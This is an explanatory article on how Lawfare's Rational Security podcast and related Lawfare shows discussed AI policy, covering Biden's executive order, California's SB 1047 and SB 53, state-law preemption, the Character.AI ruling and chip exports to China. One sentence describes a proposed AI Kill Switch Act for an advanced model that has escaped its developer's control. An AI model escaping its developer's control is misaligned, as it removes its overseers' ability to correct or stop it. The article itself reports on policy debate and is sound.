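# Rational Security, Lawfare's national-security podcast, and its discussions of AI policy

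## What is Rational Security, and who discusses AI on it?

Rational Security is a weekly podcast about national security and foreign policy, published by Lawfare, a non-profit online publication in Washington, D.C. In a typical episode, Scott R. Anderson, a lawyer who once worked for the State Department, discusses three stories from the week's news with two or three guests. Most of the stories concern wars, courts, elections and the conduct of the president. Since the autumn of 2023, some have concerned artificial intelligence: what rules the United States should set for it, which chips American companies may sell to China, and what the government may do to an AI company that refuses its terms.

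Benjamin Wittes, a former editorial writer for The Washington Post, started Lawfare as a blog in September 2010 with two law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Robert Chesney. Goldsmith had run the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, and Chesney had served on a detention-policy task force under Barack Obama. The Lawfare Institute publishes the site in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Several of the podcast's regulars hold posts at both, and many came to Lawfare from government. The journalist Glenn Greenwald has attacked the publication as too deferential to people in power, while the columnist David Ignatius has praised it as fair-minded.

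### The hosts

The podcast began outside Lawfare. Wittes (2015) announced it on 7 January 2015 in *A New Podcast*, which described an experimental podcast company that he and some friends were setting up, entirely separate from the publication. Shane Harris, then at the Daily Beast, hosted, joined by Wittes and his wife, Tamara Cofman Wittes, a Middle East scholar at Brookings. Each brought one text and one object to every episode and explained to the others why each mattered.

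That panel recorded its farewell on 21 July 2021, an episode that Patja (2021), in *Rational Security*, billed as the last "at least in our current form". On 8 September, Anderson (2021), in *Rational Security 2.0*, introduced himself, Quinta Jurecic and Alan Rozenshtein as the new co-hosts. They opened with a mock trial of Wittes for the crimes of the previous regime, then discussed the Taliban's new government, President Biden's border policy and a summer of heat waves and floods. The show has kept that mixture of clowning and legal analysis. In December 2021, Patja (2021), in *The Lawfare Podcast*, recommended it to listeners of Lawfare's main podcast as a "more casual and freewheeling conversation", so remarks from it are best read as panellists thinking aloud about the week's news.

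Anderson, Jurecic and Rozenshtein hosted the show together for three years, usually with a guest, until September 2024. Anderson closed the third-anniversary episode, on 5 September, with some news about the show's future. On 12 September Anderson, Kevin Frazier, Eugenia Lostri and Wittes launched what they called "RatSec 2.1" (Anderson, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, in *Rational Security*). Rozenshtein returned for the next week's panel (Anderson, Lapatina and colleagues, 2024), but neither former co-host appeared the week after (Anderson, Bower and colleagues, 2024). Anderson had become the only permanent member. Jurecic and Rozenshtein still appeared occasionally as guests, as the episode list in Lawfare's *Latest in Rational Security* shows.

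According to the panels listed in Lawfare's *Rational Security* feed, fourteen different people filled the three seats beside Anderson over seven consecutive editions in October and November 2026. Only Wittes and Molly Roberts appeared as many as three times. The show therefore has no standing view of AI to follow from year to year. Two segments on chip exports a year apart may share only the host, and a difference between them may reflect who was on the panel more than any change of mind.

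Lawfare celebrated the tenth anniversary of *Rational Security* on 17 September 2025, about eight months late, with an episode in which four former co-hosts each chose a topic (Anderson, Harris and colleagues, 2025). Harris chose online radicalisation among young men who commit gun violence, Wittes chose Russian drone incursions in Eastern Europe, and Jurecic brought figures on the federal takeover of policing in Washington. Rozenshtein asked why nobody but him seemed to care that the Trump administration was disregarding the law banning TikTok. None of them chose AI, which came up only at the end, when Jurecic recommended *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

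### How an episode runs

The edition of 2 November 2023, "Regulatory Cage Match", shows the format at work. Rozenshtein, Jurecic and colleagues (2023), in *Rational Security*, invited Lostri, then Lawfare's cyber fellow, to help with what they called "overlooked national security stories". There were three segments, each with a punning title:

- "BrokenAI?" took up President Biden's new executive order on artificial intelligence. Was it a responsible step, or did it threaten to put American AI development "in a regulatory cage"?
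- "Ending the Fracas in Caracas" dealt with the temporary easing of sanctions on Venezuela in return for the release of political prisoners and a promise of competitive elections.
- "Let's Get Mikey to Do It, He'll Try Anything" concerned Mike Johnson, the new Speaker of the House, and his plan to pay for aid to Israel by cutting the budget of the tax authority.

The panellists then gave their "object lessons", in which each recommends something. The name and the habit come from the objects of 2015, but the recommendations are now mostly books, television and drink. Rozenshtein recommended a satire of public statements on the Gaza conflict, Jurecic a pirate comedy, Anderson the power of love, and Lostri a video game for people whose computers could not run Baldur's Gate III.

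AI was the subject of that episode's title and first segment, but the episode also covered Venezuela and the House budget. AI's share of the show has not changed much since. Of the twenty-one segments in the seven editions of late 2026, two were about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and American limits on its exports. Another was about AI-generated videos that researchers had traced to a Russian influence operation. Episodes in autumn 2026 ran from 64 to 90 minutes, according to Lawfare's *Rational Security* page on the podcast host Acast. If the segments divide the time about equally, each gets 20 to 30 minutes, which is enough for everyone to give a first reaction and for some disagreement, but rarely enough to cover the details of a statute.

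Once a year the show replaces its usual format with a game, the "Hot Take Takedown", in which contestants defend a deliberately provocative opinion before judges. In the 2023 round, Anderson, Jurecic and Rozenshtein (2023), in *Rational Security*, judged their colleagues' takes. In 2024, the three co-hosts made the pitches, and Molly Reynolds, Natalie Orpett and Tyler McBrien, all of Lawfare, judged them (Rozenshtein, Jurecic and colleagues, 2024, in *Rational Security*). One pitch was that concerns about judicial ethics are overblown, another was that ethics requires open borders and citizenship for anyone who wants it, and the third was the question "Should we just treat AI systems like the wild animals they are?"

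The show notes, Lawfare's published description of the episode, do not identify which of the three hosts made the case for wild animals, and they omit the verdict. They also do not mention liability, though the comparison has a well-known meaning in tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. A person who keeps a tiger is generally liable for injuries caused by its dangerous nature, even if the cage was good. Lawyers call this strict liability. Under the traditional rule, the owner of an ordinary dog is strictly liable only if he knew the dog was dangerous, although many American states have changed that rule by statute. If an AI system were treated like the tiger, someone it harmed would not have to prove that the company behind it had been careless. The analogy does not settle whether the keeper would be the developer that trained the model, the business that built a product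 on it, or the customer who set it to work. Checking whether the host argued for any of this would require listening to the audio, and even then a pitch in a game that rewards overstatement is weak evidence of what the host believes.

The game was still running when Anderson, Harris and colleagues (2026) judged pitches on *Rational Security* about the President's Daily Brief, the villain of the Bourne films and Donald Trump's plans for Greenland. None of the pitches was about AI.

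### The people who talk about AI

Rozenshtein has the longest connection with AI on the show. He was a lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division before becoming an academic. He joined the University of Minnesota Law School as a visiting professor in 2017, became an associate professor in 2019 and earned tenure in 2024, according to the school's *Alan Rozenshtein* profile. He is now on leave from Minnesota and works as a "member of technical staff" at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. LawAI, a research institute where he is an affiliate, reports on its *Prof Alan Z. Rozenshtein* page that he currently works on open-source models, on how far the First Amendment restricts the regulation of AI, and on how AI and the power of the executive affect each other.

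The date of Rozenshtein's move to Anthropic matters because the podcast discusses the company, and anything he says about AI policy after joining comes from someone whose employer has a stake in the subject. His biographies at Lawfare and LawAI give no starting date. On 10 March 2026, University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by Rolling Stone and Reuters* (2026) still presented him as a professor commenting on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so he probably joined the company after that. Lawfare's website prints contributors' current biographies under old episodes, so the page for "Regulatory Cage Match", from November 2023, describes him as an Anthropic employee even though he was teaching law in Minnesota at the time.

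Frazier, who sat on the first panel of the 2024 relaunch, is a senior editor at Lawfare and directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law. He was also on the panel in September 2026 for a segment called "P(doom) and Gloom". "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end in catastrophe. Kate Klonick is a law professor at St. John's University, best known for her work on how internet platforms govern speech. Roberts, another senior editor, came to Lawfare from the editorial board of The Washington Post, where she covered technology and legal affairs.

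Anderson approaches AI from the perspective of foreign relations law. He is Lawfare's general counsel and a senior fellow at Brookings, and he was a legal adviser to the American embassy in Baghdad. Some guests on the chip segments come from intelligence work. Michael Feinberg spent most of his FBI career working against China's intelligence services. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst with twenty-five years in national security, served in the agency's China Mission Center and on the National Security Council staff under Biden and Trump. Feinberg and Curlee each sat on one of the two Nvidia panels of November 2026. Their experience equips them to judge how smuggling and espionage work, but it is less clear that they can judge how much a given chip adds to a Chinese laboratory's capabilities. Few people on the podcast have a technical background in AI.

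### Scaling Laws and the surviving record

Lawfare has a separate podcast, Scaling Laws, for listeners who want more than half an hour on AI. It is named after the regularities by which AI models improve as developers give them more data and computing power. In a typical episode, from July 2025, Frazier and Volokh (2025) spent the whole time on who is liable when an AI system generates a false and damaging statement about a real person. They focused on one paper, "Large Libel Models?", by Eugene Volokh, a law professor and senior fellow at the Hoover Institution. The episode's description lists further reading as "homework". On Rational Security, the same question would have been one of three stories, discussed with colleagues who might know little about libel.

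Lawfare posts transcripts of Scaling Laws, with a warning that they are generated by software and may contain errors, but the basic record of Rational Security is its audio and show notes. Outside sites such as Tapesearch carry machine transcripts of some Rational Security episodes. These also contain errors, so quotations need to be checked against the recording.

Show notes are reliable for the date, the panel and the questions, but they are a poor guide to the answers. The questions tend to offer two opposing views, such as the 2023 choice between a responsible step and a regulatory cage, and a reader can easily mistake one of those views for somebody's opinion. Without audio or a transcript, a panellist's article or appearance on another podcast can show what that person thinks, but not that they said it on Rational Security.

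### Four legal terms

The discussions assume familiarity with some terms from American law. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs those controls for chips and AI.

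## What did the panels say about regulating AI inside the United States?

The show's panels on domestic AI policy repeatedly discussed how strictly the law should regulate the companies that build the most capable models, and whether Congress or the states should write that law. Frazier or Rozenshtein was on nearly all of these panels, and both have debated similar measures on other Lawfare podcasts, so their general positions are easier to establish than anyone else's.

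### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three days before the "BrokenAI?" segment. Most of it instructed federal agencies to write standards and reports on subjects from privacy to biological weapons, as a Lawfare podcast noted that December. According to CyberScoop's *Biden's AI executive order and a CIA veteran*, one part required leading private developers to report their training runs and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

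The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model at the time, at about a fifth of the higher threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the models from theft and how the models had performed in testing. They did not need permission to train or release them.

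Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct industrial production for national defence and demand information from companies. Ben Yelin, a lawyer who co-hosts a podcast for N2K CyberWire, thought this looked like an abuse of the statute. He argued that the government had used the act during the pandemic to get protective equipment and vaccine supplies that the market was failing to produce, whereas reviewing advanced AI systems had nothing to do with a shortage. His objection is weaker because the order only required companies to answer questions, not to build anything. The act also allows the government to demand answers, although nobody had used that power in quite this way.

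The show notes do not record whether Rozenshtein or his colleagues thought the order was a "regulatory cage". That charge is hard to defend based on the order's text, since a company could comply by filing reports. The order's weakness was that it depended on one president. BIS proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

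Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI. Baca and McNicholas (2025), in *R&G Tech Studio Presents*, described it as choosing innovation over safety, in contrast to Biden's approach. Both presidents, though, wanted federal agencies to use AI in their own decisions. Anderson discussed this use of AI with Frazier, Anna Bower and Tyler McBrien in the 2025 segment "Aye Aye Robot", listed in Lawfare's *"The More You DOGE" Edition*.

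The White House revived part of Biden's idea in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. Lawfare reported that the White House issued an executive order in early June starting a process for developers to share models with the government before release. Unlike Biden's reporting rule, the process was voluntary.

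### California's SB 1047

While Biden's order was still in force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that went much further. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. On 10 October, Anderson, Frazier, Molly Reynolds and Katherine Pompilio discussed what the veto revealed about the AI industry and attempts to regulate it. The show notes described the bill as the "first set of meaningful safety regulations" on AI development.

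Frazier's view of it is on record from six days earlier, when Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *Lawfare Daily*, went through the bill with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning such a model, which means training a finished model further on new data. Frazier listed the main duties:

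- Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely.
- It had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparable.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" such a harm.
- From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance.

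The bill also protected whistleblowers, made operators of large computing clusters identify their customers, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. California's attorney general could sue over violations.

Rozenshtein asked whether the bill amounted to a negligence law that the state could enforce before anyone had been hurt. Frazier thought that was a fair reading. An earlier draft had demanded "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, which comes close to promising a result. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, concerns how the developer behaves. Ball objected that nobody knew what careful behaviour looked like in such a fast-changing field, or how much help from a model counted as materially enabling a crime. Frazier added that researchers did not know which tests would reveal a dangerous model. He had interviewed the bill's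 author, state senator Scott Wiener, who insisted that the wording was clear.

Late amendments partly addressed the complaint. They would have required developers to publish their safety plans, and comparing a developer's plan with other companies' plans would have helped show whether it had been careful. Ball liked this part. Frazier was uneasy about how the amendments had come about. He said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had too much influence over the debate and that legislators needed independent experts.

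The three argued longest about open-source models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Rozenshtein admitted he liked open-source AI on almost ideological grounds, and he feared the bill would in effect ban advanced versions of it. A company that publishes its weights cannot see what people do with the model, and users can train away its safeguards. If the law holds the company responsible for what users do, publishing a very capable model becomes very risky. Ball pointed out that the drafters had dropped the shutdown requirement for open-source models, though Frazier noted that it still applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning one. Ball still doubted that the bill could coexist with open versions of the far more capable models he expected within three or four years.

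Newsom's reasons for the veto were in tension. The Dynamist's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond* (2024) quoted his complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". He also warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Rozenshtein found the message puzzling because the second criticism supports regulating more models, yet Newsom presented the veto as a defence of innovation.

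Ball saw some sense in it. OpenAI had just released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power while it worked on a question. It led several benchmarks but probably fell below the bill's training threshold. That was a good reason to doubt that the size of a training run would keep identifying the most dangerous models, but it didn't justify leaving the companies that build them without any duties.

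The participants also disagreed about whether to regulate AI sector by sector. Ball feared a separate rulebook for every use of AI, from dentistry to plumbing. He preferred to rely on existing law and amend it only where experience showed a gap, as with malicious deepfakes. Rozenshtein thought regulation by sector was the only realistic future, and gave the example of lawyers, who must already check that the cases in their briefs exist.

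Frazier challenged the bill's opponents to produce an alternative. Ball and Rozenshtein had argued in Lawfare that June that the subject should be left to Congress. Frazier said that if so, Congress should now pass something, and could start with a safety hotline and a right for employees to warn the public. Rozenshtein was sceptical of much of the AI safety movement, but he put his P(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, at perhaps 5 per cent, which he still considered a big problem.

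California then passed a narrower law, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, called it a frontier AI transparency law. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It drops SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care, yearly outside audit and kill switch. The result is close to what Ball had wanted to keep from SB 1047, except that legislators kept the threshold of 10^26 operations despite the lesson he drew from o1. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York also passed an AI safety law, as OpenAI's head of global affairs noted in Lehane (2026), *AI raises the stakes for national security*.

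### The proposed ban on state AI laws

Between the veto and SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI. On 22 May 2025, the House passed by one vote a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, the ban would have blocked states and cities from enforcing virtually any law that regulated AI, a term the bill defined broadly.

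Six days later, Anderson, Rozenshtein and Frazier discussed it in "Paving Over the Playing Field", part of an episode entirely about AI. According to the show notes, the question was whether preemption was prudent, given the competition with China, or would shield AI companies from accountability even where they endangered the public.

SB 1047 shows why the industry wanted a single national rule. As Ball explained in 2024, the bill would have applied to any company that distributed a model in California or employed one person there, and so to practically every AI company in the world. One of its sponsors called it approximately federal. Only Californians elected the legislators who would have set those terms, and other states could have added conflicting ones. The argument about China is less convincing, at least against a law like SB 53, because a developer that can pay $100 million for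 a training run can also afford to publish a safety plan.

The case against the ban was that it would have blocked state laws while Congress offered nothing in their place. A state that wanted to protect children from chatbots, or voters from deepfakes, would have had to wait ten years or hope for a federal statute. Without a transcript, neither side can be attributed to a particular panellist, and a preference for federal rules should not be read as support for the ban. Rozenshtein had written that Congress should take the lead on frontier models. Frazier had said that a patchwork of state laws was unhelpful, but also that Congress had to act itself if it held the states back, a condition the House provision did not meet.

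Supporters had put the ban in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate rules also require each provision to affect the budget, so the Senate version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. A last attempt at compromise, with a shorter ban and more exceptions, failed, and on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The first episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025) was about the defeat.

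Republican leaders tried again late in the year, this time with a must-pass bill, but did not get a deal. The Institute for Law & AI calculated that, outside the budget process, they would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster and so would have to offer some federal regulation in exchange.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The guest on *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025) was Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham law professor who had predicted that the order would fail as soon as it reached court. An executive order cannot preempt state law without a statute, or a rule that a statute authorises, so the government would have to show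 that a state law conflicted with existing federal law or the Constitution. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Jakub Kraus discussed the order on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*, along with the split between Silicon Valley Republicans and MAGA populists, which helps explain why a Republican Congress had not passed the ban.

In June 2026, preemption was still a proposal. OpenAI published a framework for federal regulation that included it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised the framework because states could lose their powers before a working federal system was ready to replace them. OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the methods for measuring risk, the definitions of its thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Another Lawfare podcast covered the same case against broad preemption. Eight days after OpenAI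 published its framework, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aircraft regulation.

### The Character.AI ruling

The last segment of the May 2025 episode, "Speechless", covered a lawsuit brought under existing law. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. On 21 May, Judge Anne Conway of a federal district court in Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims.

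Judge Conway said she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", as quoted in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). The show notes overstated this, reporting that she had "concluded that the AI's output was not itself protected speech". The difference matters because the case was at an early stage, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Conway found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech, but they could have tried again with more evidence. She also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The Center for Humane Technology's *What Would We Lose If Machines Had Legal "Speech"?*, which featured Garcia's lead lawyer, described the ruling more carefully than the show notes, saying that the judge had rejected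 the defence "for now".

Anderson, Rozenshtein and Frazier discussed whether the holding was correct and what it would mean for the industry. AEI, a conservative think tank, published a piece arguing that it was wrong. The law professor Larry Lessig had taken the opposite view in a 2021 essay, arguing that the First Amendment should not protect words a machine produces without human intention. But the Constitution also protects people who want to read or hear something, as a chatbot's users do. If courts fully accepted that argument, a state law controlling what chatbots tell children would have to pass some of the strictest tests in constitutional law.

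Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the question, so Conway's order is an early decision that other judges may follow or ignore. California legislators had meanwhile passed AB 1064, a bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. Newsom vetoed it, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, responded with a ballot initiative containing similar provisions, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

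### AI money and AI persuasion in elections

By the summer of 2026, the fight over regulation had moved into election campaigns. Anderson, Frazier, Roger Parloff and Molly Roberts discussed it on 26 June in "Grok the Vote". Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, had just lost the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan to Micah Lasher. The show notes put the AI money in the race at more than $40 million and described the contest as something of a national referendum on whether voters care about AI safety.

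That total combined spending by the AI industry and by supporters of AI safety, so it does not show how much more one side spent than the other. One defeat also does not show that voters rejected regulation, because Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and had his endorsement, which counts for a good deal in a local primary. The spending may matter more for its effect on other politicians. Legislators considering an AI bill now know that sponsoring it can bring millions of dollars into their next race, some of it from the bill's opponents.

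The panel also discussed how AI could influence voters. Parties in Malaysia were using chatbots to reach voters, and a new American study had found that frontier models were more persuasive than before and perhaps less politically neutral than people had hoped. A persuasive chatbot can change an election only if undecided voters spend time talking to it and still hold their new opinion on polling day. A slight political slant in a general assistant could matter more, because people who ask it about a candidate don't expect a campaign message.

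Anderson and Roberts returned to the subject just before the midterms, with Natalie Orpett and Michael Feinberg, in "Deepfake in the Heart of Texas". The two Russian videos, which researchers attributed to the Storm-1516 operation, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual abuse. According to the show notes, a similar operation had targeted Tim Walz in 2024, and the Trump administration had since dismantled much of the federal government's system for countering foreign interference. The panel discussed how worried Americans should be, and what would happen if the administration itself cited foreign meddling to cast doubt on the results. Rules for AI developers would do little to stop such videos if their makers used open-source models and worked from Russia.

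### The alarm of September 2026

In September the show returned to the dangers of the models themselves, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that could improve itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, AI stocks fell, and politicians in Washington renewed their calls for regulation. According to the show notes for "P(doom) and Gloom", Anderson, Frazier, Parloff and Ariane Tabatabai discussed whether fears about AI safety had finally reached the mainstream, and whether the public should be as worried as the people building the systems.

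In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi described two of the bills Congress already had to work with that year, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to deal with an advanced model that had escaped its developer's control.

Ball had pointed out in 2024 that any such law faced an obstacle, because people inside the leading laboratories know much more than anyone else about what their next models will do. He therefore wanted to begin with transparency, and Frazier's proposed right to warn was meant to serve the same purpose. Coxon's resignation made one insider's judgement public. To decide whether Coxon was right, legislators would also need the companies' test results, which Biden's order had required the largest developers to hand over until Trump revoked it.

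## What did they say about selling AI chips to China and other countries?

The United States has some power over other countries' AI industries because advanced models need very large numbers of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits. China has engineers, electricity and money, but it cannot yet make as many chips of similar quality.

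Rational Security devoted at least five segments to AI chip sales abroad between January 2025 and November 2026. No transcripts of these segments have been found, but Frazier and Rozenshtein, who between them appeared on three of the panels, also interviewed specialists about chips on other Lawfare podcasts.

### Why restrict chips at all?

The first Trump administration restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the Biden administration extended the restrictions to the most advanced AI chips in October 2022. On Scaling Laws in August 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Rozenshtein that Biden's officials had two aims that were hard to reconcile. They wanted to hold back Chinese AI because they expected AI to matter for national security. They also wanted Chinese companies to keep buying American chips, so that Chinese chipmakers would have fewer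 customers. They therefore banned sales of chips above a certain performance level and allowed sales of weaker ones.

Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just below the limit. One, the H20, is poor at the heavy computation needed to train a model but good at running a trained one.

Rozenshtein doubted that this compromise could work. He said China was not North Korea, and suggested that it would try to build its own chips if the United States withheld the best ones, even if it could still buy second-rate ones. Winter-Levy replied that critics of the sales also expect China to try to build its own chips. China was already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its chip industry, and it would not spend less because Nvidia sold it a few more chips. If so, the sales give China computing power and gain the United States little beyond revenue.

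Winter-Levy argued that the controls were working. He cited the Trump administration's estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, could produce about 200,000 chips a year, compared with millions from Nvidia. He also said that nearly every Chinese AI company had called a lack of chips its biggest obstacle. This is good evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show how much the shortage has slowed Chinese models.

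### DeepSeek, January 2025

The first of the five segments came on 29 January 2025, in the "Don't Cry for Me, Lawfare" edition. Peter Harrell, who had been senior director for international economics on Biden's National Security Council, joined Anderson, Frazier and Lostri. The segment, "Talk to Me When They Get To 'Project: The Fifth Element'", covered two pieces of news. The White House had announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. Days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek indicated that it had matched leading American models at a lower cost, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

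The panel discussed what this showed about competition in AI and how the United States should respond. For his object lesson, Harrell recommended *Freedom's Forge*, Arthur Herman's history of American industry in the Second World War, as a case study in industrial policy.

The chips DeepSeek used suggest that export controls had not failed, although many people took the company's success as proof that they had. DeepSeek reported training the model underlying its breakthrough on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China, which the United States had allowed until October 2023. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told Rozenshtein that people generally believed DeepSeek had used H100s, bought before the controls took full effect or smuggled in afterwards. By either account, DeepSeek needed American chips and could get them because the controls came late or were evaded.

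DeepSeek's methods did expose a weakness in the rules, however. Its R1 was a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1. Egan explained that such models need fast memory, which the H20 had in abundance because the American limit applied mainly to arithmetic performance. Reasoning models can also generate data for training their successors, so the H20 could help with training, even though officials had tolerated it because it was bad at that task.

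### The AI Diffusion Rule and the Emirates

Chips can also reach China through other countries. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, and Frazier interviewed Egan and Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation about it for Lawfare Daily. Heim said the rule was meant to stop smugglers from importing chips into a neighbouring country and carrying them over the border, and to stop Chinese companies from using chips in other countries by renting them over the internet.

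The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips everywhere in the world, then made exceptions that depended on the destination:

- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Australia, could import chips with few restrictions.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off.
- Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, and companies that met security conditions could install more.

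It also controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order.

Frazier found the number of countries in the middle group "shocking", since the group included NATO members. He asked both guests to argue against the rule. Egan sympathized with the complaint that it would damage trust in American technology, and she mentioned the European Commission's objection that it divided the EU's single market. Heim said critics mainly worried that China would supply whatever the United States withheld, but he saw little sign of that yet. Huawei's best chip was about four years behind Nvidia's, and among roughly 250 AI models whose hardware was known, he had found only two trained on Huawei chips. He recommended checking again every year.

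Egan thought the rule might survive the change of president because it fitted Donald Trump's stated aims and gave him something to bargain with. But his administration dropped it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, partly to let American firms sell advanced chips to the Gulf states, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Leading AI developers and cloud companies had argued that the limits would push countries towards Chinese suppliers. They also wanted Gulf money to help pay for new data centres.

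Anderson, Rozenshtein and Frazier discussed the repeal on 28 May in "Oh Sure, Now He's Into Free Trade", the opening segment of the "Hi, Robot!" edition. They talked about how chip exports should fit into American strategy and what the new administration seemed inclined to do. Trump had just signed a deal with the United Arab Emirates that, Reuters reported, could bring the country 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Diffusion Rule's basic quota would have allowed it about 50,000 in total over nearly three years.

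There is no record of what the three wanted in place of the rule, but Heim's interview offers a way to judge the deal. Since October 2023 the Emirates had needed a licence for each shipment, and officials negotiated the conditions in private. The Diffusion Rule would have published the conditions and applied them to everyone. Its repeal brought back bargaining with one government at a time. A separate deal can impose equally strict security terms, but it is harder for outsiders to find out what they are or whether anyone enforces them.

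### The H200, December 2025

Policy on direct sales to China changed repeatedly during 2025. The administration effectively banned the H20 in April, relented in July, and in August agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Rozenshtein called the deal "nuts". Egan pointed out that Trump was already talking about allowing a better chip.

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. That same morning, a federal prosecutor in Texas had announced an operation that intercepted $160 million worth of smuggled H100s and H200s, as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* pointed out.

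Anderson, Rozenshtein and Ariane Tabatabai, a former State and Defense Department official, discussed the decision on 17 December in "Once You Pop, You Can't Stop". They talked about why Trump had made it and how it fitted his new National Security Strategy, which treated competition with China as mainly economic. The show notes mentioned that the sales might jump-start China's AI industry or make it reliant on American technology.

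The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it was much better than the H20. The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications and from outside estimates for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best widely produced chip at the time.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 128 | 3.2 |
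| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 |

The H200 was about 25% faster than Huawei's chip at arithmetic, and its memory was 50% faster. That lead is smaller than the controversy might suggest, and the number of chips sold matters more. If Huawei could make only 200,000 chips a year, selling China 200,000 H200s in a year would give the country more than twice the new computing power that Huawei's chips alone would provide. Huawei could not easily catch up by building more chips, because export controls also covered the high-bandwidth memory they need.

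The argument for selling depends heavily on software. Developers who have written programs for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and Heim had cited AMD as a company with excellent hardware but a much smaller market share. If Chinese laboratories kept using Nvidia, Huawei would have less revenue and fewer outside programmers improving its software, and the United States could still cut off supplies later.

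That option is less useful than it sounds, because chips already delivered keep working after a ban, and the Chinese government can support Huawei whether or not Chinese laboratories buy from Nvidia. A guest on ChinaTalk called the decision "a disaster". The discussion there also covered the military balance and the opposition of much of the AI industry, which needs chips itself.

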